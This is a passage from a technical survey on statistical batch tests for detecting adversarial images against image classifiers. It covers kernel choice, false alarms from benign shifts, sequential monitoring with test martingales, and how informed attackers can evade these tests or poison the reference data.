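The choice of γ also affects the test's power. If γ is far larger than the distances between images, all similarities are close to 1. If it is far smaller, each image is similar only to itself. In both cases the averages are of little use for telling the two sets apart. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of inputs, but this distance depends mostly on how clean images differ from one another.

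Gao and colleagues compared the original test with one that chose γ to maximise its estimated power, still using a Gaussian kernel on pixels. The tuned test performed much better on CIFAR-10 against both FGSM and the random-search attack Square, so part of the earlier failure came from an untuned kernel. Tuning leaves less data for the test, because the defender must set some aside to choose γ. Choosing and testing on the same data would produce too many false alarms.

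They also criticise the earlier tests for assuming that adversarial images are independent of one another. An attacker who makes several versions of one photograph breaks this assumption. But dependence makes the ordinary test reject too often, which can't explain why it missed the attacks.

#### Dimension

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) examined the effect of dimension in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They compared two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in one coordinate, then added coordinates in which the distributions are identical. The added coordinates don't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, but the power of the MMD test fell as the dimension rose, at every kernel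 width they tried.

The extra coordinates add random variation to the distances but no evidence. With d coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between two draws from the same distribution averages 2d and has a standard deviation of √(8d), which is about 79 for 784 coordinates and 157 for 3,072. The difference in means adds only 1 to the average when the two draws come from different distributions.

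For normal data, the median heuristic gave the highest power of all the kernel widths tested. For data from Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, larger widths worked better. A defender therefore can't rely on the heuristic to give the best width.

Reddi and colleagues note that if the means differ by 1 in every coordinate, the total difference grows with the dimension and the test loses power only slowly. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel, but in directions that vary from image to image, so much of the change may average out. Since CIFAR-10 images have only four times as many dimensions as MNIST images, dimension alone is unlikely to explain why the test succeeds with 50 images on MNIST but fails with 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

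Gao and colleagues' own test avoids pixel distances. Its kernel compares semantic features, the activations of a late layer of the classifier, in which adversarial and clean images differ much more than in their pixels.

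## What an alarm does and does not show

A test can raise an alarm without an attack, whether it compares confidences, pixels or internal features. When attacks are rare, an alarm is more likely to come from a harmless change in the data or from chance.

### Faulty cameras and new photographs

Sun and Lampert simulated camera faults by altering the 100,000 ImageNet test images. For each fault, they looked for the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) flagged every one of 10,000 batches at α = 0.01. "None" means that even 10,000 images were not enough:

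| Change to the images | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur (σ = 1) | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Pixel noise (σ = 20) | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% dead pixels | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Brightness halved | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
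| Upside down | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Mirrored left to right | None | None | None | None | None |

A software update that swaps two colour channels can set off the same alarm as an attack. On three of the five networks, the swap changed the confidence distribution more than replacing every image with a photograph of an unfamiliar animal did.

The strength of the alarm also doesn't reliably indicate how severe the fault is. When random black and white dots replaced 60% of the pixels, KS(conf) needed 30 images to detect the fault on NASNetAlarge. At 80% it needed 1,000, because the network was assigning the images to the class "window screen" with roughly its usual distribution of confidence.

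USAD combines two statistics, and Zhou and colleagues measured how often each one raises an alarm when the data changes harmlessly, in this case from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs of the same ten classes. Variance discrepancy (VD) is based on the spread of internal features, and perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is based on their response to random noise. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.8% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both flagged every batch altered with PGD at ε = 4/255.

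These benign rates are low partly because the batches are small. A rough normal approximation suggests that with 1,000 images on each side, VD would flag more than half of the CIFAR-10.1 batches.

One remedy is to sound an alarm only when the difference exceeds a size known to be harmless. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, PCD still detected 99.6% of the PGD batches and VD detected 99.9%. They leave a formal test of this kind, with guarantees, to future work. The defender would need examples of the harmless change in advance, and a higher threshold would reduce power more against diluted attacks than against obvious ones like PGD.

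*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead describes a method that raises an alarm only when a model's performance has fallen too far. A harmless change of camera would not set it off, but measuring performance requires some labels, or assumptions that can replace them.

### A different mix of classes

The clean confidence distribution is an average over classes, weighted by how common each class is. Classifiers are more confident on some classes than on others, so a change in the class proportions can shift the overall distribution even if the images within each class look the same.

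In the earlier invented example, suppose half of the clean images belong to easy classes, with a mean confidence of 0.96, and half to hard classes, with a mean of 0.88. If the share from hard classes rises to 62%, the batch mean falls by 0.0096. The mean test on 1,000 images then raises an alarm about 80% of the time, the same rate as if 6.4% of the images were adversarial.

Sun and Lampert would count an alarm caused by a change in class proportions as a success. In their example, a supermarket's customers suddenly buy only cheap products, and an outlier detector misses the change because no single product is unusual. For a defender looking for attacks, such an alarm is a false positive. Per-class softmax tests are especially prone to these false positives. If they can detect 9% contamination aimed at one of ten equally common classes, they will react just as strongly when that class's true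 share rises from 10% to 18%.

The defender can reduce the problem by matching the reference set to the batch, for example by using clean images from the same camera and hour of the day. But this leaves fewer reference images for each comparison. If 1,000 reference images are spread evenly over 24 hours, each hour has about 42, and the smallest share of adversarial samples that the mean test can detect in a batch of 1,000 rises from 8.9% to about 31%.

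Matching the reference set's class mix to the test batch is difficult, because the defender knows only the batch's predicted classes. If an attacker makes the classifier label many images "truck", a reference set with equally many trucks removes the excess of "truck" predictions as evidence of the attack.

Another option is to compare confidences separately within each predicted class. This removes most, but not all, of the effect of a changed class mix. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of cats as dogs and 5% of dogs as cats. The share of images labelled "cat" that are really dogs is 5% when the two animals are equally common, but 17% when 80% of the animals are dogs. These mislabelled dogs probably have lower confidence than real cats.

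Testing each class separately also leaves fewer images for each test. In the invented example, splitting the batch into ten classes of 100 images and applying the Bonferroni correction raises the smallest detectable share of adversarial images from 6.3% to about 12%, if those images are spread evenly across classes and confidence varies as much within each class as overall. With 1,000 classes, each test would have only about one image.

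*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) separates the two kinds of evidence by using one test for changes within classes and another for changes in the class mix. But the method uses true labels, so a defender who substitutes predicted labels can no longer separate the two cleanly.

### Testing every hour

Repeated tests produce false alarms even if nothing changes. With hourly tests, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts false alarms from 1.2 a day to one in about 42 days, but at least one in a year is still almost certain. The stricter level also raises the smallest share of adversarial images that the mean test can detect in a batch of 1,000, from 6.3% to 9.9%.

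Too many false alarms can make a test useless in practice. Sun and Lampert cite studies in which operators who got frequent false alarms ignored them or switched off the system.

Testing a growing batch after every new image also makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* notes that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

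#### Betting against clean data

A test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if monitoring never ends. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each image arrives, that the data are no longer clean. If the data are clean, the bets must be fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never grows.

For example, let p be an image's percentile among clean confidence scores, as a fraction. For clean images, p is uniform with a mean of ½. A gambler who expects confidence to fall can place a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p after each image. An image at the 10th percentile multiplies it by 1.4, and one at the 90th by 0.6. The average factor on clean data is 1.

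By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on a clean batch is at most α. At α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, which would take nine images if each were at the 10th percentile. If more than 5% of clean runs reached 20, a gambler who stopped there would finish with more than the starting wealth of 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard version that computes each p-value from the data observed so far. After a lasting shift, though, the altered images become part of that data and begin to look typical. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, 2026) avoid this by comparing every score with a fixed reference set. They monitor the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities.

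A fixed set of n images gives only an estimate of the clean distribution, so a bet that looks fair may be slightly favourable. The method therefore applies a penalty to each bet in proportion to its size. The simplest penalty rate is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than this rate. If α and δ are both 0.05, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is just under 10%.

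The penalty limits what the monitor can detect. With 1,000 reference images and δ = 0.05, the penalty rate is 0.043, so wealth can grow on average only if the mean percentile differs from ½ by more than 0.043. A contaminated share π can move the mean percentile by at most about π/2. Shares below roughly 9% therefore produce no lasting growth in wealth, however long the monitor runs. With 50,000 reference images, this limit falls to about 1.2%.

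#### Shifts that come late

The gambler also typically loses money while the images are clean. In the example above, typical wealth shrinks by about 4% per clean image, so only about 1% is left after 100 images. If an attack begins then, the gambler must first win back those losses.

Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, and each gambler does not bet until then. Because the shares add up to 1, the guarantee still holds. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the clean period, and they prove that no method with a guarantee that has no time limit can achieve a slower order of growth. Classical detectors avoid this growing delay, but they control only the average time until a false alarm, and a false alarm will eventually happen.

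The experiment tested the method on a vision transformer, using clean images followed by heavily corrupted ImageNet images. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method with the same kind of penalty. All the images after the change were corrupted, but none was adversarial. The theory also assumes a lasting shift, so a short burst of adversarial images might end before the wealth reaches 20.

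Controlling false alarms in this way does not separate attacks from harmless changes. According to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), conformal test martingales generally can't distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. In one of its simulations, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a change in class mix that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted martingales that adapt to changes in the inputs while watching for more serious ones. That could reduce alarms from benign shifts, but the monitor might also adapt to a slowly growing attack.

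### Clean inputs that resemble one another

All these guarantees can fail if clean inputs depend on one another, as consecutive video frames do. If every pair of confidence scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the batch mean is

(σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A batch of m inputs with pairwise correlation ρ has an effective sample size of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), the number of independent inputs that would carry as much information about the mean. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 91, and no batch can exceed 100.

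At α = 0.05, a mean test that ignores this correlation flags about 31% of clean batches. With a corrected threshold, the smallest detectable share of adversarial samples in the invented example rises from 6.3% to about 21%. The defender can estimate the right threshold from many separate runs of consecutive clean images, or use a resampling method for dependent data, such as the wild bootstrap that Gao and colleagues use. Keeping only every hundredth frame weakens the dependence but leaves far fewer images to test.

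### When attacks are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an attacker contaminates one batch in 1,000, and the test has α = 0.01 and a power of 0.9. Among 100,000 batches, it flags 90 of the 100 contaminated ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are correct.

Lowering α to 0.0001 raises this to 90% if the power stays at 0.9. In the invented example with 1,000 images, the test keeps that power only if the attacker contaminates 12.7% of the batch, up from 9.1%.

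Harmless shifts are a harder problem, because the distributions really do differ and a stricter α cannot fix that. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 batches contain a harmless shift that is as easy to detect as the attack. Even at α = 0.0001, the test raises about 900 alarms for harmless shifts, 10 by chance and 90 for attacks, so only 9% of the alarms come from attacks.

### Flagging a batch or flagging its inputs

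Per-input detectors have the same difficulty with rare events. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1,000 queries, 1% of them adversarial. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 benign inputs, so even if it caught all 10 adversarial ones, about five out of six flags would be wrong.

The number of flags can still be good evidence that a batch is unusual, even when most of the flagged images are clean. Suppose the detector catches 90% of adversarial images. A clean batch of 1,000 has about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of 7, so a batch test at α = 0.05 can raise an alarm at 62 or more. If 3% of the batch is adversarial, the expected count is about 76, and the test almost always raises an alarm, but only about 27 of those 76 flagged images are adversarial.

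Pooling weak evidence helps, but it doesn't make very low contamination easy to detect. At 1% contamination, the expected count is 58 or 59, and the batch test detects the attack about a third of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which used 100 reference images, USAD flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000 at the same contamination rate.

### After the alarm

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system could respond to an alarm by slowing down requests from the source, switching on defences that need more computation, or sending the inputs to a person. Sun and Lampert prefer a passive test, which alerts an operator but leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged. If only 8% of alarms are right, automatic blocking would mostly affect innocent users, so a quick check should come first.

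The easiest way to check an alarm is to test a second batch. If the attack continues, requiring two alarms in a row at α = 0.01 raises the share of correct alarms in the earlier example from 8% to 89%. The second test also needs new reference images, because an unrepresentative reference set can cause both alarms. A harmless change that persists will also trigger both alarms.

To find the cause of an alarm, the defender can compare the batch with records of camera changes and software updates, and test each source separately. An alarm confined to one account suggests an attack more strongly than one that appears on every camera at nightfall, although an attacker can spread images over many accounts.

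Labelling a random sample shows whether the change does harm. If the classifier normally gets 10% of images wrong, a sample of 200 should contain about 20 errors. If 6.4% of the batch is adversarial, it should contain about 32. Harder clean images could cause the same increase, so the reviewer also has to look at the errors. Dark or blurred photographs suggest a camera problem, while sharp pictures of ordinary objects that the classifier has given absurd labels are better evidence of an attack.

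## Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows the test can try to contaminate a batch without setting off an alarm. Sun and Lampert expected such an attacker to defeat KS(conf), because an adaptive attack aims both to fool the classifier and to avoid detection. But Grosse and colleagues had argued in 2017 that, in theory, an attacker cannot mislead a statistical test.

### The argument that adversarial data must be detectable

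A classifier learns only an approximation of each class's true distribution. An adversarial image of a cat still belongs to the class "cat", so it fits the true distribution. But Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial images can't follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then get them right. They conclude that a consistent test, whose power approaches 1 with enough data whenever two distributions differ, must eventually detect the attack.

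As stated, this argument compares adversarial images with the classifier's approximation of the true distribution, but the reference set contains real images, which follow the true distribution itself. The simpler version, based on error rates, avoids this problem. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong. It gets all successful adversarial examples wrong by definition, so the set of inputs it misclassifies has probability 0.05 under the clean distribution P and 1 under the adversarial distribution A. The total-variation distance between P and A is therefore at least 0.95.

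The inputs do differ, then, and by a lot, but a defender without labels can't test for this particular difference.

Consistency also doesn't limit how many inputs a test needs, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the number may be infinite. Their Gaussian-kernel test on raw inputs is consistent, yet it failed on 10,000 adversarial photographs in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. Grosse and colleagues' experiments on informed attackers covered only batches diluted with clean inputs and batches that combined several attacks, and none of those attacks aimed to evade the test.

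### What a summary discards

Even an unlimited supply of inputs doesn't help if the defender replaces each input with a score that has the same distribution for clean and adversarial data. Processing the inputs can't increase the total-variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set. Each set of scores has the same probability as the set of inputs that produce those scores. The largest difference over sets of scores is a maximum over only some sets of inputs, so it can't exceed the maximum over all of them. The χ² divergence, which sets the limit on every test, also can't increase.

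For example, suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on 70% of clean images and 0.80 on the other 30%. An attack might make every answer wrong and still produce the same two confidence values in the same proportions. The distance between the input distributions would be at least 0.95, but the distance between the confidence distributions would be zero. A KS test would flag these batches exactly as often as clean ones, regardless of batch size.

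The KS test is consistent only for differences in confidence, whereas the argument by Grosse and colleagues establishes a difference in the inputs.

A test that uses a single confidence score per input is the weakest against such an attacker. To cause an error, the attacker only needs to give a wrong class the highest probability. In a ten-class model, that probability can be anything from just above 0.1 to 1, so fooling the classifier barely restricts the distribution of confidence. Testing the full softmax vector restricts the attacker more, and testing the semantic features restricts them further still. If the features of adversarial and clean images have the same distribution, so do their confidences, but the confidences can have the same distribution even when the features don't.

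### Smaller differences need much larger batches

An attacker can weaken the test without exactly matching the mean confidence of clean samples. In the invented example, the attack lowers mean confidence by 0.15, and the smallest contaminated share that the mean test can detect with 80% power in a batch of 1,000 is 6.3%. This share is inversely proportional to the difference in means, so it rises to about 31% if the attacker cuts the difference to 0.03.

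| Difference in mean confidence | Smallest detectable share, 1,000 images | Smallest detectable share, 10,000 images | Images needed to detect a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 1,600 |
| 0.03 | 31% | 9.9% | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 30% | 360,000 |
| 0.003 | None | 99% | 4 million |

With a difference of 0.03, the defender needs a batch 25 times as large, or 25,000 images, to bring the smallest detectable share back to 6.3%. These figures assume that the mean confidence on clean images is known exactly. If it is estimated from 1,000 reference images, the smallest detectable share is 44% for a batch of 1,000 and 32% for a batch of 25,000, so the reference set has to grow as well.

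In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) model a defender who looks only at how often each value occurs and an attacker who may change the values by a limited average amount. They find that, for very large samples, the defender can reliably tell two sources apart as long as this limit is below the earth mover's distance between them, which is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. They call this distance the security margin, and it stays the same if the defender knows the sources only through samples.

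The result gives a conditional guarantee when applied to confidence. If the attack in the invented example lowers confidence across the whole range, the earth mover's distance equals the difference in means, 0.15. With enough data, a defender can then reliably detect any attacker who can't shift the confidence of the adversarial images by an average of 0.15. A limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee this by itself, because the defender would also have to prove how far a perturbation of size ε can move the confidence.

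### Spreading an attack over many batches

Dilution is a separate weakness: an attacker can spread adversarial images across many batches without disguising any of them. Suppose the defender tests 1,000 images every hour and the attacker has 600 adversarial ones. They make up 60% of a batch if the attacker sends them all within one hour, but only 2.5% of each batch if the attacker spreads them evenly over a day. At 2.5%, the mean test flags each batch only about 26% of the time.

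However, the defender can pool images from many batches. A test on all 24,000 images from that day has a detection limit of about 1.3% adversarial images, so it would almost certainly detect the attack. Pooling over more days also forces a patient attacker to slow down, because the number of adversarial images that can stay below the limit grows only with the square root of the number of images tested. It rises from about 310 in one day to about 1,700 in 30 days, or 56 a day.

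The size of the reference set again limits the gain. With 50,000 reference images, the mean test's limit can't fall below 0.9%, or about 210 adversarial images a day, however long the defender collects data. Pooling over a month also makes a change of season or a software update more likely to set off the alarm.

### Tampering with the reference set

All the tests assume that the reference set is clean. If a share ρ of it comes from the same attack as the adversarial images in the batch, the difference between the batch and reference distributions is

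(π − ρ)(A − P).

If 5% of the reference set is adversarial (ρ = 5%), a batch with 10% adversarial samples looks as if it had only 5%. If the batch and the reference set have equal adversarial shares, the test sees no difference between them and has no power beyond its false-alarm rate. More data can't correct this, because the reference set is contaminated. The guarantee on false alarms also fails, since a clean batch now differs from the reference set.

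A defender can accidentally add adversarial images to the reference set when keeping it up to date with recent batches that raised no alarm. Several per cent of the images in a batch of 1,000 can be adversarial without raising an alarm.

Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, extend their model to an attacker who can insert fake samples into the reference data. The defender knows what share is fake but not which samples. They define the blinding corruption level as the share of fake samples that makes reliable distinction impossible. If the attacker can't also alter the batch, their equations imply that this level is

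d / (1 + d),

where d is the total-variation distance between the two sources. For two sources that never overlap, d is 1 and the level is one half. For a batch with 10% contamination and a distance of 0.4 between adversarial and clean scores, d is 0.04 and the level is only 3.8%.

This is lower than the 10% in the simpler calculation for two reasons. The fake samples can have any values, so each one can distort the reference distribution more than an ordinary adversarial image can. The defender also needs extra tolerance to avoid false alarms no matter which reference samples are fake. The level is lower still if the attacker can replace genuine samples instead of only adding fake ones.

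*On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes dcMMD, a robust kernel test by Schrab and Kim that controls false alarms even if someone has replaced up to a chosen share of a sample with arbitrary values. The test raises the threshold for the MMD, and for a Gaussian kernel the increase is 2√2 times the tolerated share. Contamination can raise the MMD by at most √2 times the contaminated share, so a test that tolerates 5% tampering can't reliably detect contamination below 10%, even with unlimited data. The test also offers no protection if the attacker changes every sample slightly.

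The simpler precaution is to collect the reference set before deployment and store it where users can't reach it. But a fixed set goes out of date, and harmless changes in the inputs then cause more false alarms.

### An adaptive evaluation of USAD

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD, which combines VD (feature spread) and PCD (response to random noise), against attackers who knew these statistics. The experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255 and α = 0.05, and every image in each batch was adversarial. The table gives the power of each test against ordinary PGD and against an adaptive attack aimed at that test:

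| Batch size | VD, ordinary | VD, adaptive | PCD, ordinary | PCD, adaptive | USAD, ordinary | USAD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.486 | 0.388 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.326 | 0.828 | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.416 | 0.958 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.546 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

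Performance against ordinary attacks did not reliably predict performance against attackers who knew the test. With 10 images, VD had perfect power against PGD but a power of only 0.186 against the adaptive attack. With 50 images, its power against the adaptive attack was still only 0.614. PCD was weaker against PGD but lost much less power under the adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread more easily than the sensitivity to noise while still fooling the classifier.

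USAD did better than either component, with a power of 0.818 at 10 images and 1.000 at 30 or more. This suggests that an attacker finds it harder to suppress both statistics together than either one alone. However, each test was run against a different attack, so the results don't show that VD and PCD would have missed the images that USAD detected.

#### A second adaptive attack

In the paper's appendix, USAD did worse against an adaptive version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Again with 50 images per batch, it detected 44.8% of wholly adversarial batches, and PCD detected 41.5%. PFD, a recent single-image detector, caught none of the images in its own version of the attack. Zhou and colleagues present the result as evidence that USAD is more robust than PFD, but USAD still missed more than half of the batches, whereas it had caught every batch of that size in the PGD experiment.

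Part of the drop may come from the small size of the perturbations rather than the attempt to evade detection. Their average Euclidean length was 0.072, while a perturbation with ε = 4/255 can have a length of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment with 50 images, VD detected even an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack only 45% of the time. The appendix gives no result for USAD against an ordinary version of the attack with the same settings, so the two causes can't be separated.

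#### When larger batches help

Zhou and colleagues reply to the threat of adaptive attacks that their tests regain power as the batch grows. The PGD results support this, since the power of all three tests rose with batch size. The paper also gives the condition for it. Reliable detection requires

nm/(n + m) × π² × (separation)²

to exceed a constant that depends on the false-alarm rate and the desired power. Here the separation is the difference between clean and adversarial data in the quantity that VD or PCD measures. If an attacker removes it, no batch is large enough, and Zhou and colleagues say themselves that a larger sample "cannot compensate for an absent signal".

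Here too, the size of the reference set limits the benefit of a larger batch. With 100 reference images, nm/(n + m) is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, so a batch 20 times as large provides less than three times as much evidence.

Both adaptive experiments used undiluted batches, and Zhou and colleagues used ordinary PGD when they diluted batches with clean images. The results therefore don't show how USAD would perform if an informed attacker also mixed adversarial images with clean ones. For PCD, dilution would weaken the remaining signal in proportion to π. For VD, it could do the opposite. The spread of features in a mixed batch is

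V_Q = (1 − π)V_P + πV_A + π(1 − π)M²,

where V_P and V_A are the spreads of clean and adversarial features and M is the MMD between them. Suppose an attacker makes V_A equal to V_P, but the adversarial features are still centred somewhere else. A wholly adversarial batch then has the same spread as a clean one, while a batch that is half adversarial differs from it by M²/4. Dilution would make this attack easier for VD to detect, unless the attacker also matched the centres.

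### Defences against informed attackers

Using several statistics forces the attacker to match all of them, and USAD's results suggest that this can help. Correcting for multiple tests makes each test moderately less sensitive. If the defender in the invented example runs ten tests with a Bonferroni correction, the mean test's limit for 1,000 images rises from 6.3% to 8.6%. But a fixed list of statistics still only summarizes the data, so an attacker may be able to match the whole list. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) defeated several kinds of detectors, although they also found that adversarial examples that match clean data at one layer of a network may still differ from it at another.

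Keeping the test secret offers weaker protection. Security researchers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender can still keep smaller elements secret, such as the reference images. *GeoDetect* (2026), which studies detection for models that process images and text, includes an adaptive evaluation in which the attacker knows the model, the score and the calibration rule but not the clean reference batch. Hiding the reference batch does little to protect a test on confidence if the attacker has clean images from the same source. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two clean sets of 1,000 confidence scores each is typically only about 0.04, so an attacker who matches one set will nearly match the other.

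The defender could also choose a statistic at random for each batch. If an attacker has matched four out of five possible statistics, each batch has a one-in-five chance of being tested with the fifth. Over ten batches, the chance of using it at least once is 89%. Running all five on every batch would catch the attack sooner but would require a slightly higher threshold, so random choice makes most sense when there are too many possible statistics to run. Random choice doesn't help if the attacker has given clean and adversarial features the same distribution, because any function of those features then has the same distribution for both.

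Secrecy and randomness also work better with a passive test. If an alarm visibly blocks users or slows their requests, an attacker can learn which batches pass.

Matching the clean distribution may still weaken the attack, because the attacker has to do this and fool the classifier within one perturbation budget. Some images that would have fooled the classifier may no longer do so. In the invented example, cutting the difference in means from 0.15 to 0.03 lets the attacker hide five times as many images. This benefits the attacker unless the share of images that fool the classifier falls to less than a fifth of its previous level.

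An attacker who knows the test can sometimes evade it and still fool the classifier almost every time. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) reduced the detection rate of a logit-based detector for single images to about 2% or less, at a 5% false-alarm rate, while still fooling the classifier more than 99% of the time. Evaluations of a batch test should therefore measure both how often it raises an alarm and how many errors an informed attacker can cause before it reaches a given power.
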